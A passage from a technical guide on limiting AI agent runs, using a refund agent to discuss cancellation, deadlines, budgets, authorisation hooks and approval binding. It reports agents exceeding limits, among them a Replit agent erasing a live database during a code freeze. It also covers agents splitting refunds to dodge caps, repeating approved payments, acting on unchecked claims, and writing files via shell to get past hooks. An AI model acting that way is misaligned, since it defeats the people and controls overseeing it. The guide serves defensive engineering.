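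In one HTTP mode, the Model Context Protocol client for Ruby sends a request and its cancellation notice over separate connections, so the notice can arrive first. The server can then ignore the notice because it refers to an unknown request, and carry out the refund when the request arrives. Meanwhile, the program that cancelled the request has received a "cancelled" error.

The *Tasks* extension to the Model Context Protocol handles longer jobs somewhat better. A server can answer a tool call with a task number, which the runtime uses to look up the task's status. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it need not stop the work, and the task may still end as "completed". The extension allows the runtime to stop tracking the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation request. The shop's runtime should instead keep checking until the task reaches a final status, because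 "completed" may mean that the customer has been paid.

### Stopping the caller does not stop the service

An MCP server often just passes requests to another service. Even if it stops as soon as it is cancelled, it may have already sent the refund request to the payment service. Cancelling or killing a caller does not stop or undo a request that a service has accepted. The payment service runs on its own computers and has its own copy of the request, which it can process after the shop's runtime has exited.

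What a stop achieves therefore depends on when it arrives:

| When the employee stops the run | What the runtime can still do | The 40 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| The model is writing the refund call | Discard the call | Not sent |
| The runtime has the call but has not sent it | Refuse the call | Not sent |
| The runtime has sent the request and has no reply | Stop waiting, or ask the service to cancel | Possibly sent, now or later |
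| The service has confirmed the refund | Withhold the email | Sent |

In the third case, the runtime should not record the refund as cancelled just because it stopped waiting for a response. In the last case, reversing the payment would take a new action, such as asking the customer to return the money, and that action can also fail. A stop function reduces further damage, but calls still need to be checked before they are made.

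### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a stop function only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for certain uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026, which requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing them must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

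The article does not define "safe state". Killing a process in the middle of a payment would stop the agent but leave it unclear whether the money had moved, which is hard to describe as a safe state. An orderly stop fits the term better. A chat message that the model may or may not follow seems unlikely to qualify as the "similar procedure".

None of this applies yet. Under the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must generally comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only refunds orders for an online shop probably falls outside the high-risk categories, so the shop would need a stop function for its own protection rather than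 to satisfy Article 14.

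## How do deadlines and budgets limit a run?

A stop button helps only if someone is watching the run. For unwatched runs, developers set a deadline and budgets for the turns, tool calls, tokens or dollars the run may use. When a run reaches one of these limits, the runtime stops it in much the same way as when an employee asks for it to be stopped.

### Timeouts and deadlines

A timeout is the longest time that one operation may take. A deadline is a fixed moment by which work must stop. gRPC, a widely used system that lets a program on one computer call functions on another, works with both. According to gRPC's *Deadlines*, a program can convert a timeout into a deadline by adding it to the current time when the call starts. If a task needs several operations, each one gets a new timeout, but the deadline stays the same.

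Suppose the shop wants a lookup with `list_refunds` to take at most a minute, and gives each call a timeout of 30 seconds. If the call times out and the runtime retries it twice, after pauses of 5 and 10 seconds, and both retries also time out, the lookup takes 30 + 5 + 30 + 10 + 30 = 105 seconds, although no call exceeded its limit. With a 60-second deadline on the whole lookup, the second attempt would start after 35 seconds and have 25 seconds to finish, and the runtime would not make a third. For this reason, Akka's *What happens when a model call hangs instead of failing?* recommends separate limits for the call, for the step that contains the call and its retries, and for the whole run.

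A deadline also needs a clock that does not jump. A computer's system clock shows the time of day, and a person or a time server can correct it at any moment. Simpson, Jewett and colleagues (2012), in *PEP 418*, a proposal for the Python language, warned that such corrections can make a timeout end too early or too late. If someone sets the clock back an hour during a run limited to 120 seconds, the run could last an hour and two minutes. Go's *Proposal* for measuring elapsed time gives the example of a leap second, which most computers handle by repeating 23:59:59. A program may read 23:59:59.995 and, ten milliseconds later, 23:59:59.005, and so calculate that −990 milliseconds had passed.

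Operating systems therefore provide a second clock, called monotonic, which never goes backwards and so measures elapsed time reliably. It starts from an arbitrary point, so it can't give the time of day. Erlang ADK's *Runtime safety and admission control* describes setting a deadline for a queued run by adding the permitted wait to this clock's current reading. Readings from different computers can't be compared, so if a run pauses and resumes on another computer, its remaining time has to be saved with it.

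### How much time may one call use?

A call may use its own timeout or the time left in the run, whichever is smaller, after the runtime has set aside a reserve for recording the result. Suppose the refund run has 120 seconds. It has spent 70 seconds working and 20 waiting for the manager's approval. The refund tool has a timeout of 60 seconds, and the runtime keeps 5 seconds in reserve:

```
time left in the run  = 120 − 70 − 20      = 30 seconds
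time for the call     = min(60, 30 − 5)    = 25 seconds
```

Without this rule, the runtime could wait for the payment service until 30 seconds after the run should have ended. Without the reserve, the call could use up all the remaining time, and the supervisor might kill the run before the run could save the refund's number or record that no reply had come.

The rule is especially important for runtimes that check the time only between steps. BeamAgent checks a run's time limit between steps and tool calls, and cannot interrupt a tool that is blocked on a slow connection. If the run is still going after the limit and a grace period have passed, BeamAgent terminates it by force and returns a different error, `:execution_timeout`. The forced stop is unnecessary if the call ends on time.

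### Passing the deadline on

The refund tool may call other services, and it needs to pass them the remaining time. In gRPC's example, a client requests a profile from a user server at 13:00:00 with a two-second timeout. After half a second, the user server needs data from a billing server. It sets a timeout of 1.5 seconds on that call, so both servers time out at about the same moment as the client.

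gRPC sends the remaining time instead of the deadline itself because the clocks of two computers may disagree. If the billing server's clock were three seconds fast, a deadline of 13:00:02 would already have passed when the request arrived. In Java and Go, gRPC passes deadlines on by default, while in C++ the developer has to switch this on. gRPC sets no deadline of its own, so a client whose developer forgets to set one can wait practically forever.

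An agent runtime can do the same for sub-agents and tool servers. If a refund agent with 25 seconds left starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent should get at most 25 seconds minus the time the parent reserves for itself. A deadline, however, doesn't stop work on its own. A gRPC server automatically cancels a call whose deadline has passed, but the developer must still write code that notices the cancellation and stops any work the call started. A payment service run by another company may not accept a deadline at all, in which case the deadline only makes the shop stop waiting.

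gRPC's name for the resulting error, `DEADLINE_EXCEEDED`, sounds like a failure. But gRPC's *Status Codes* warns that, for operations that change something, a client may get this error "even if the operation has completed successfully", for instance because the reply was slow. gRPC also points out that the client and the server each decide separately whether a call succeeded, and may reach different conclusions. When the 25 seconds run out, the shop's runtime has learned only that it has no reply.

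### Temporal's four timeouts

Temporal, the service for long-running jobs, has a separate timeout for each way in which an activity can stall. Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* defines them as follows:

| Timeout | What it limits | What a retry does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-To-Start | Time in the queue before a worker picks up the task | Starts it again |
| Start-To-Close | One attempt, from pickup to finish | Starts it again |
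| Schedule-To-Close | The whole activity, with its queueing, retries and pauses | Nothing |
| Heartbeat | The gap between two heartbeats | Starts it again |

Start-To-Close is an ordinary timeout, and Schedule-To-Close acts as a deadline. For the lookup, the shop would set Start-To-Close to 30 seconds and Schedule-To-Close to 60. Temporal requires developers to set at least one of the two, but the default for the other gives little protection. Schedule-To-Close is infinite by default, so an activity with only a 30-second Start-To-Close can keep retrying for as long as its retry policy allows.

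Temporal strongly recommends setting Start-To-Close because its server cannot directly detect that a worker has crashed. The server waits for the timeout to expire, then schedules another attempt if the retry policy allows one. Retrying works well for the lookup, but the shop should limit the refund to a single attempt, since the first request may have reached the payment service before the worker crashed.

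Start-To-Close must be longer than the longest attempt that could still succeed, so it detects crashes slowly. Temporal gives the example of an activity that takes anywhere from five minutes to five hours. Its timeout must exceed five hours, so a crash in the first minute would go undetected until the timeout expired, about five hours later. With heartbeats and a heartbeat timeout of one minute, Temporal would detect the crash about a minute after the last heartbeat. However, it advises against heartbeats for quick requests to another service, and a refund is normally such a request.

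Temporal rarely recommends setting the Schedule-To-Start timeout, which limits how long a task can wait in a queue. Temporal does not retry a task when this timeout expires, because a retry would only put the task back into the same queue.

### Turns, tool calls, tokens and money

A time limit does not bound what a run costs, since a fast model can make many expensive requests in two minutes. Agent libraries therefore offer other budgets, and their defaults differ widely. OpenAI's *Running agents* gives a default of 10 turns for the JavaScript version of its Agents SDK. OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one request to the model plus any tool calls that follow. Pydantic AI, a Python library, allows 50 model responses by default. Google's *Runtime Configuration* gives a default of 500 model calls for its Agent Development Kit. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and the open-source library Strands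 Agents (documented in *strands.types.agent*) have no limit unless the developer sets one.

| Library | Limit on turns or responses | Other limits, all off by default | When the library checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI | 50 | Tool calls, tokens, cost | Responses at the start of each step, tool calls before they run, tokens and cost after each response |
| Claude Agent SDK (Anthropic) | None | Cost | Cost after each response |
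| Strands Agents | None | Tokens | Turns and tokens at the start of each turn |

In the Claude Agent SDK, the refund run takes three turns, because the closing sentence counts as a turn along with the refund and the email. With a limit of two, the agent would refund the customer and email her, but the run would still end with the error `error_max_turns`. A program that restarts the run after every error would then refund her again. According to OpenAI, developers using its Python library can supply a function that returns a prepared final answer when a run reaches its turn limit. For the shop, that answer should list the calls the agent has already made.

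Whether the last refund goes out also depends on when the library checks its limits. If the response that contains the refund call pushes the run over its token limit, Pydantic AI stops before acting on that response, so the shop sends no refund. Strands Agents checks only when the next turn begins, so the refund goes out, but the run then stops and the customer gets no email. Pydantic AI's order is safer for tools that move money, while Strands' order ensures that every tool call in the conversation has a result, and a program can later continue from there.

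A limit on turns controls cost only loosely, because the runtime sends the whole conversation to the model on every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the tenth request contains 10,000 tokens and the first ten requests total 55,000. A hundred requests would total 5.05 million, about 92 times as many. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns.

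A limit in dollars is more direct, but a run can overshoot it because the runtime can count the cost of a response only after the provider has returned it. In *Budgets*, a tutorial for Anthropic's hosted agents, Avilla (2026) gave a market-research agent a cap of 10 cents. It stopped after 11 tool calls, having spent 12 cents. A single agent can exceed its cap by at most the cost of one response, but sub-agents that are still running can add to the excess. To keep a run below a certain sum, a developer has to set the cap somewhat lower. Pydantic AI can count the input tokens before it sends a request, which requires an extra call to the provider. The count prevents an oversized input but cannot predict the length of the answer.

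Anthropic's hosted service pauses a session that reaches its spending cap instead of ending it. After Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. Pausing is a considerable advantage when a run's tool calls have effects, because the resumed agent still has its earlier calls in the conversation.

Developers also need to check what a budget counts:

- **Sub-agents.** The Claude Agent SDK adds their spending to the total and, at the cap, refuses to start new ones. But Pydantic's *Durable Execution with Temporal* warns that if a tool running as a Temporal activity calls another agent, that agent's usage never reaches the parent's limits unless the developer's code returns it.
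- **Retries.** Pydantic AI's 50 responses do not include requests that failed and that the provider's own software repeated, so the provider may receive more than 50.
- **Models without a known price.** Pydantic AI only issues a warning when it cannot calculate a cost, and the run continues without an effective cost limit. Anthropic's hosted service refuses to create the session.
- **Other runs.** Pydantic notes that its per-run limits do not cover a day, a customer's share of an allowance, or several workers that draw on one budget. A hundred runs can each stay under a dollar and together cost a hundred.

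None of these dollar limits includes the money that the agent pays out. A run that uses two cents' worth of tokens could refund thousands of dollars. A limit on calls to each tool is more useful here. *Usage limits & run control*, from the small Python library yaab, shows a run that may call `charge` once and `send_email` once, with a check before every call. The shop could likewise allow one `create_refund` call per run, and it should count each call when the runtime sends it. Pydantic AI's limit counts only tool calls that succeed, so the agent might be able to send a second refund request after the first ended in a timeout error.

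### How long should a deadline be?

Shorter deadlines leave more outcomes unknown. Suppose the payment service answers 99% of refund requests within 2 seconds and 99.9% within 10. In 100,000 refunds, a 2-second timeout would leave about 1,000 without a reply, and a 10-second timeout about 100. Most of these customers would probably get their money, but someone would have to check. A timeout shorter than the operation is worse. Google Cloud tells users of its Spanner database that an operation that takes two seconds will never succeed with a one-second deadline, however often the client tries, and that each attempt adds load to the database.

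Long deadlines tie up capacity. According to Akka, a call that hangs is in one respect worse than one that fails, because no error triggers a retry or an alarm and the call keeps its place in the runtime. If the shop allows 16 refund runs at once and the payment service stops responding, 16 stuck calls block all other refunds. A 10-second timeout clears the blockage in 10 seconds, if the runtime also returns the permits, while a five-minute timeout makes customers wait five minutes even to be told that their refund was refused.

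gRPC gives no single figure and advises developers to estimate the time from what they know of the whole system, including which calls run one after another. It also suggests making the deadline a setting, so that engineers can lengthen it when a new release turns out to be slow. Google Cloud recommends the longest time in which a response is still useful. By that test, a refund deserves a generous timeout. The reply is the simplest proof that the money has moved, and it stays useful for as long as the run can record it. A lookup can have a much shorter one, because the runtime can repeat it without harm.

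### Does waiting for a person stop the clock?

In the 120-second run, the 20 seconds the manager took to decide counted against the deadline. If the clock had stopped while she decided, the refund call could have had min(60, 120 − 70 − 5) = 45 seconds instead of 25. If she had taken an hour, the run would have expired before she approved the call.

There are good reasons to pause a run's time limit while it waits for approval. The limit exists to catch a run that is stuck or working too long, and a waiting run is neither. A waiting run also need not occupy a process or a permit, since OpenAI's *Results and state* describes how a program can save a paused run and resume it after a later review.

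But circumstances can change while the run is paused. During an hour's wait, a colleague may have refunded the same order by hand, or the customer may have changed her mind. A request approved on Monday may be wrong by Friday. It is therefore better to set both a budget of working time that pauses during the wait and a time limit on the approval request that keeps running. If a manager approves the request before it expires, the runtime should check the order again before sending the refund.

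A tool call should also not stay open while it waits for a person's answer. Temporal compares two ways to request a review that may take a week. In the first, one activity sends the request and stays open until the answer arrives, with a one-week timeout. If the worker crashes before sending the request, nobody knows that a review is due, and Temporal does not retry for a week. In the second, a short activity with a one-minute timeout sends the request and ends, and the answer arrives later as a separate message. The same crash then delays the request by a minute.

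### Starting a change near the deadline

Suppose the refund run has 8 seconds left when the model requests `create_refund`. The 5-second reserve leaves 3 seconds for the call. The runtime could reasonably try a lookup in that time, since a late answer would waste only a little time. But a refund that takes 4 seconds would go through after the runtime had stopped waiting, and the run would have no time left to look for it.

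A runtime can avoid this by setting, for each tool that has effects, a minimum time that must remain before a call can start. For the refund, the minimum might be 18 seconds: 10 for a slow reply, 3 for a read-back (a query to see whether the refund exists) and 5 for the reserve. If less time is left, the runtime refuses the call and ends the run without attempting the refund. The customer waits a little longer, but a new run with a full 120 seconds can safely make the refund, because the old one never sent a request.

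The same applies to the other budgets. An agent that issues the refund on its last permitted turn can't send the email, and one with two cents left may not be able to pay for the response that requests the email. The runtime can check all of these limits together, just before it sends the call.

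## How does an authorisation hook decide whether a tool call may run?

Just before the runtime sends a call, the authorisation hook decides whether it may run. The hook makes this decision in code, not through instructions to the model. UT Austin's lecture on agents, *Authorization you build*, shows the difference with an accident from July 2025. An agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives, although its user had repeatedly told it that the code was frozen. A hook could have refused the command, but the freeze existed only as words in the conversation, and the agent had a credential that worked on the live database.

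### Where the hook belongs

The hook should run after the arguments are final and before the runtime executes the call. Runtimes often change arguments after the model has written them, for example to fill in a default or remove a secret. Suppose the hook approves a refund of 4,000 cents, and later code mistakes the amount for dollars and multiplies it by 100. The runtime would then request a refund of $4,000 instead of the approved $40.

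In the Go package *agent* (2026), a developer can rewrite the model's arguments before the runtime checks them against the schema. The authorisation hook, `BeforeToolCall`, runs after that check. Docker's agent runtime, documented in *Hooks*, separates rewriting from authorisation more strictly. Hooks that change arguments run one after another, and then hooks that guard the call receive the final arguments, which they cannot alter. If an older type of hook later rewrites the call, the runtime runs the guards again on the new version.

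Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK lets one hook both check and rewrite a call. It runs all matching hooks in parallel and in no fixed order, so Anthropic advises developers not to rely on one hook running before another. If the shop needs to correct an amount and then check it, one hook should do both.

### What the hook receives and returns

A hook needs the identity of the run and user, the name of the tool the model has requested, and the tool's arguments. The Claude Agent SDK supplies the session's identifier, the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier for the call, plus the sub-agent's identifier if a sub-agent made the request. The Go package also supplies the conversation so far. This history can help enforce rules such as "look up the order before refunding it", but it also contains text written by the customer, which the hook should not treat as fact.

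The Go package's hook can only block a call and give a reason. The Claude Agent SDK supports all of the following:

| Decision | What happens to the refund call |
|---|---|
| Allow | The call may go ahead, unless a later check stops it |
| Deny | The runtime does not send it and gives the model a reason |
| Ask | The runtime holds it until a person decides |
| Defer | The turn ends, and a program can resume the call later |
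| Changed arguments | The runtime uses the hook's arguments instead of the model's |

Changing arguments is useful for adding a value the model should not choose, but it is a poor way to enforce a limit. If the hook cut a $400 refund to $50 without telling the model, the model might still email the customer about $400. In the Claude Agent SDK, the new arguments replace the whole set, so a hook that returns only a new amount loses the charge number, but Docker's runtime replaces only the arguments that the hook supplies.

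A denial should include a reason, which the model receives in place of a result. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks in which an attack had led the agent to a forbidden action. Agents completed 9 of the tasks safely without structured feedback, 37 with it, and 55 when they used the reason to make a new plan.

Giving the reason for a denial can also help the model get around the rule. If the denial states a limit of 50 dollars, the model may split a 400-dollar refund into eight. The shop therefore needs to limit the number of refunds as well as their size. The shop can also stop a run that keeps trying. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that asks a person after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends.

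The hook must also respect cancellation. If an employee stops the run while the hook is waiting for an answer, the call should not go ahead when the answer comes. Before version 2.1.208 of Claude Code, the program underlying the SDK, the call could still go ahead.

### A policy for the refund

The shop wants to allow one refund per run, of at most 50 dollars, to the customer named in the task. In Python, the policy could look like this:

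```python
def authorise(run, tool, args):
    if tool == "list_refunds":
        return allow()

    if tool == "create_refund":
        charge = payments.get_charge(args["charge"])
        if charge.customer != run.customer:
            return deny("This charge belongs to another customer.")
        if not 0 < args["amount"] <= 5000:
            return deny("The limit is 50 dollars.")
        if not run.take_refund_slot():
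            return deny("This run has already used its refund.")
        return allow()

    if tool == "send_email" and args["to"] == run.customer_email:
        return allow()

    return deny("No rule allows this call.")
```

Suppose the model makes four refund calls in this order. All of them are well formed, so they pass the schema check.

| Call | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `ch_812`, 40000 | Deny | 400 dollars exceeds the limit |
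| `ch_977`, 4000 | Deny | Another customer made this payment |
| `ch_812`, 4000 | Allow | It meets all three conditions |
| `ch_812`, 4000 | Deny | The run has used its refund |

The last call is identical to the one before it, so a rule based only on the arguments would allow both. The hook therefore has to keep a count. A runtime may handle several calls at once, so `take_refund_slot` checks and updates the count in a single step. If the check and update were separate, two refund calls in the same reply could both pass the check before either updated the count.

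The hook counts a refund when it allows the call, so it rejects the fourth call even if the third never got a reply. But this also prevents the agent from retrying after a definite failure, such as an error because the payment service was down for maintenance. The runtime could then subtract the refund from the count, if the service has confirmed that it made no refund.

If the shop wants a manager to approve every refund, the hook can return "ask" in the cases where it now allows the refund. The hook still denies requests that break a rule, so the manager never sees them. If she declines a request, the slot stays used, so the agent cannot ask her again with a slightly different amount.

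### Rules that belong to the run

The rule about the customer cannot be a setting for the whole shop, since each run has a different customer. The program that starts the run should set `run.customer` from the shop's own order records before the model reads anything. Otherwise, a complaint email with planted instructions might change who gets the money. In some libraries, such as BeamAgent, each run already supplies its own tools and limits.

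Sub-agents need the same rules and must share the same count. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for agent permissions, issues a signed token for each permission that states the agent, the action, the resource, the session, an expiry time and a number of calls. An agent can pass a permission to another, but only for the same action and resource, with no more calls and no later expiry. Under those conditions alone, a parent allowed to make the refund once could create two sub-agents that could each make it once. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, creating a sub-agent's permission therefore uses up or reserves part of the parent's.

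### Facts the hook should look up itself

The refund call contains a charge number but no customer, so the hook uses the payment service to look up who made the payment. A model sometimes acts on what a customer says without checking it, so the hook does this lookup even though the model has probably read the order already and relying on it would often work.

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Near-Miss*. They gave six models 50 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline, with four attempts at each, and had another model play the customer. For instance, the airline's rules allow a cancellation within 24 hours of booking. If the customer says that she booked this morning, a careful agent looks up the booking before cancelling it. Some agents cancelled without looking it up. When the customer was telling the truth, the database still ended up in the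 correct state, and an ordinary test would count the run as a success.

The researchers found these cases using ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into guard code for each tool. They replayed the guard for every call that changed data. Whenever the guard looked something up, they searched the agent's earlier calls for the same information. If the agent had never obtained it but the outcome was still correct, they counted a near miss.

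Near misses occurred in 8.4% to 17.3% of the runs that contained a call to change data. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate, and Qwen2.5-72b (8.4%) and GPT-oss-120b (8.6%) had the lowest. Qwen's rate is misleadingly low because it made many changes that the task did not require, which increased the number of runs counted. Agents most often failed to check whether a new flight was still available.

The study covers one benchmark and models that are no longer the newest, so its rates may not apply to a refund agent today. The detection method looks sound because it agreed completely with one researcher's labels on about 400 runs, although Rabinovich and colleagues also used those runs to choose the method. They used the guards only to examine finished runs, but ToolGuard can also run the guards before each call. A hook that does its own lookup, like the one in the refund policy, works even if the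 agent skipped that lookup.

### When a rule is missing or the check fails

The last line of the refund policy denies every call that no rule allows. If a developer adds a tool that changes a customer's address and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent cannot use the tool, and the developer soon finds out. If the policy instead allowed such calls by default, the agent could use the tool without any check, and nobody would notice until something went wrong.

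The same reasoning applies when the check itself fails. `payments.get_charge` may raise an error, and the runtime then has no decision. Current software differs on what happens next:

| Software | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | The hook before a tool call crashes | The call continues to the other permission checks |
| Claude Agent SDK | The same hook exceeds its time limit | The runtime blocks the call |
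| Docker's agent runtime | A guard crashes or exceeds its time limit | The runtime blocks the call |
| Mastra | The function that decides whether to ask a person crashes | The runtime asks a person |
| ADK Elixir | Nobody answers an approval request, by default within 60 seconds | The runtime denies the call |

The crash in the Claude Agent SDK is the dangerous case because, if the shop's settings approve `create_refund` in a later step, a bug in the hook removes the 50-dollar limit while everything seems to work. Developers can prevent this by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`. The setting also matters for hooks that Claude Code calls over the web, since according to Anthropic, an error page or failed connection otherwise lets the action go ahead. An outage of the shop's policy server would then disable the policy.

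Denying by default means that if the payment service's lookup is down, no customer gets a refund until it works again. This is usually acceptable, because a late refund is easier to put right than a wrong one. A business that can't accept such delays can give selected people an emergency override. UT Austin's lecture recommends stronger identity checks, logging and a later review for these overrides, and warns against treating an approver's absence as permission.

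### The order of checks in the Claude Agent SDK

The hook is often only one of several checks, and a developer who misunderstands their order can leave a call unchecked. According to Anthropic, the Claude Agent SDK goes through up to six steps:

1. **Hooks.** The SDK runs the developer's `PreToolUse` hooks. A hook can deny the call. If it allows the call, the SDK still applies the deny and ask rules.
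2. **Deny rules.** If a rule forbids the call, the SDK refuses it in every mode.
3. **Ask rules.** If a rule requires confirmation, the SDK sends the call straight to the `canUseTool` callback in step 6.
4. **Permission mode.** The mode `bypassPermissions` approves almost everything that reaches this step, and `acceptEdits` approves many changes to files. The default mode passes the call on.
5. **Allow rules.** The SDK approves the call if the developer has listed the tool in `allowed_tools`.
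6. **The `canUseTool` callback.** This is a function that the developer writes, often to show the call to a person. The SDK runs it only if no earlier step has settled the matter.

If several hooks in the first step disagree, deny takes precedence over defer, defer over ask, and ask over allow. Suppose one hook checks the refund policy and allows the call, while another looks for signs of fraud and defers it. The SDK defers the refund, and a program can resume it after an investigation.

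The order of the last two steps can cause a limit to be skipped. A developer might put the 50-dollar limit in `canUseTool`, because its name suggests that it decides whether the agent can use a tool, and also put `create_refund` in `allowed_tools`, because the agent needs it. The SDK then approves every refund in step 5 and never runs the function with the limit. The TypeScript version prints a warning about this combination but does not block the call. A limit that must apply to every call belongs in a `PreToolUse` hook.

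Despite its name, `allowed_tools` lists the tools that the SDK approves in advance, not the only tools that the agent may use. If the list contains only `Read` but the mode is `bypassPermissions`, the agent can still run shell commands and edit files.

For a refund agent that runs unattended, the shop could use a `PreToolUse` hook that blocks on failure, list its three tools in `allowed_tools`, and set the mode to `dontAsk`, which turns any request for approval into a denial. Some built-in tools, such as those that read files in the agent's working directory, would still need no approval, so the shop would have to remove them with `disallowed_tools`.

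Hooks with similar names behave differently in other products. In Docker's runtime, the `pre_tool_use` hook runs only when the runtime is about to ask for approval, so it misses calls that the settings approve automatically. The `tool_guard` check runs every time. A team that copied its refund hook into Docker's runtime as `pre_tool_use` could therefore leave automatically approved refunds unchecked.

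### Erlang ADK's compiled policy

Erlang ADK has a simpler system. *Runtime safety and admission control* describes a policy that the program compiles once and cannot change afterwards. For the shop, it might read:

```erlang
{ok, Policy} = adk_runtime_policy:compile(
  #{id => <<"refunds-v1">>,
    agents => #{allow => [<<"RefundAgent">>]},
    tools => #{allow => [<<"create_refund">>,
                         <<"list_refunds">>,
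                         <<"send_email">>]},
    max_argument_bytes => 4096}).
```

If the developer leaves out the allow list, the policy allows no tools. A tool on both the allow list and the deny list is denied, as are arguments in a form that the policy can't measure. By default, the arguments of one call may take up to 64 kilobytes, and a message may take up to one megabyte. *Runtime safety and admission control* also specifies that the runtime checks the final tool name and arguments against the policy before it considers human approval. A denied call never becomes an approval request, so a person cannot approve a call that the policy forbids.

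This policy is easier to understand than six steps with several modes, but it can express much less. It compares names and sizes, so it would allow a refund of 40000 cents as well as one of 4000. The shop would still need its own code to check the amount, the customer and the count. Starting Erlang ADK does not enable the policy. A developer has to compile it and pass it to the runtime before it gives any protection.

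### Binding an approval to one exact call

When a hook returns "ask", the person must approve a specific call, not a general aim. If a manager agrees to "sort out this customer's complaint", the agent still chooses the amount and recipient of any payment. UT Austin's lecture proposes that the agent prepare the complete action, with its targets, values and conditions, and that the person then approve that exact action.

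Mastra's *Human-in-the-loop*, from the documentation of a TypeScript agent library, shows how to limit an approval to the exact call that was approved. In one of its examples, a manager must approve a refund. The runtime computes a fingerprint from the tool's name and arguments when it shows her the call, and stores the fingerprint if she approves. Just before execution, a hook computes the fingerprint again and looks for a stored match. If the amount has changed from 40 to 45 dollars, there is no match and the hook blocks the call. If there is a match, the hook deletes the stored fingerprint so that it cannot be used twice. Mastra advises keeping the fingerprint in persistent storage, along with the user, run, call and policy version, because an approval held only in memory disappears if the server restarts.

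A manager may want to correct a call instead of rejecting it. TanStack's *Tool Approval* lets the approver replace the arguments while approving, and the server checks the whole decision again before running the tool. Managers can make typing errors too, so the shop's 50-dollar limit should also apply to the manager's corrected arguments.

The fingerprint proves that the call has not changed, but the runtime must also recheck the order after the wait. UT Austin's lecture adds an expiry time to each approval (15 minutes in its example) and conditions to test just before the call. For the refund, these might be that the charge has no earlier refund and that the customer's case is still open. If a condition no longer holds, the runtime should discard the approval and prepare a new request. A colleague could still issue a refund between the check and the call.

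### Does an approval cover a second attempt?

Suppose the manager approves the 40-dollar refund, the runtime sends it, and no reply arrives. The model then requests the same refund again. She approved only one refund, but a runtime that treats the second request as a new call may issue a new permission for it.

Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. In their example, a user confirms one transfer of 500 dollars. The system creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the message confirming this gets lost. The agent asks again, the system creates a second token, and the user pays 1,000 dollars in total. Each token was used only once, as intended, but the user's one decision was used for two transfers.

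Agents created this situation in 39.8% of 10,152 test runs by requesting an equivalent action again after an uncertain result. The runs tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, with three runs per model family for each action and each of four kinds of uncertain result. The rate was 58% when the action had succeeded but the reply was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. A system that tracked only tokens issued a new one for every repeated request. Four published security systems for agents, including Progent and AIRGuard, also accepted fresh permissions in every tested case, because they check whether an action is allowed but not how often.

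The researchers' remedy, CapLease, records the decision instead of the token:

```
action        = (user, operation, arguments, resource)
authorisation = (action, confirmation, number of uses)
```

The confirmation is the specific occasion when the manager said yes. If the model repeats the request, CapLease finds the existing record for the same action and confirmation and creates nothing new. If the shop owes the customer another 40 dollars next week, the manager confirms again, which creates a new authorisation.

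Each permitted use goes through three states. It is *issued* when CapLease creates the record. It becomes *prepared* when the runtime claims it, just before sending the call, and only one claim can succeed. It becomes *committed* when the service returns a receipt. The claim also produces a fixed key, which the runtime sends with the call. If no reply arrives, the use stays prepared, and the runtime may resend the call with the same key. A payment service that recognises the key returns the earlier result without paying again.

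The manager's approval therefore covers finishing the attempt she approved, but not a new refund. This holds only if the service recognises keys. In tests of CapLease with a service that did not, a crash after the payment but before the receipt led to a second payment. With a service that did, no duplicates appeared in 12,000 tests in which the process was killed and restarted.

CapLease also has to detect when two calls are equivalent, since a model may write the same refund with or without an optional argument. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, adding rules for each tool reduced the share of missed pairs from 13.9% to 0.9%. A strict comparison is riskier in a duplicate check, where a mismatch can let a repeated refund through and cost 40 dollars, than in Mastra's fingerprint check, where a mismatch only blocks a call that someone can approve again.

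Developers can get this protection without CapLease's signed tokens. A second version that kept the same records on a server, without the tokens, did equally well. The shop could use a database table that rejects a second row for the same action and confirmation. In the tests, the whole procedure took about a millisecond per call. The protection relies on correct descriptions of the tools. Labelling tools with effects as read-only led to an unsafe action in 97% of the 9,584 test cases.

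### What a hook cannot judge

A hook can check the arguments of a call and whatever it can look up, but not all the consequences. The refund policy allows a 40-dollar refund to a customer who never sent her parcel back, unless the hook can check the shop's records of returns. The hook can check that the email goes to the right address, but it would need another model to judge whether the text is true. Because the rules apply to one run, they also don't catch patterns across runs, such as 100 refunds of 50 dollars to 100 accounts that the same person controls.

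Shell commands are much harder to judge than refunds, because one command can do many things. In the Claude Agent SDK, a hook attached to the tools for writing files does not run if the agent writes the same file with a shell command. A deny rule for a folder also covers common shell commands that write there, but the agent can still write a script that opens the file and then run the script. A rule that searches commands for dangerous words has the same weakness, because a harmful command need not contain them.

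The hook can be another model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks shell commands and other risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that these can't sway it towards a bad decision. In Anthropic's early tests, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Fifty-two cases are too few to give a precise rate, but even a much lower rate would be too high for payments, because simply comparing the amount with 5000 avoids such errors.

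### Approval by habit

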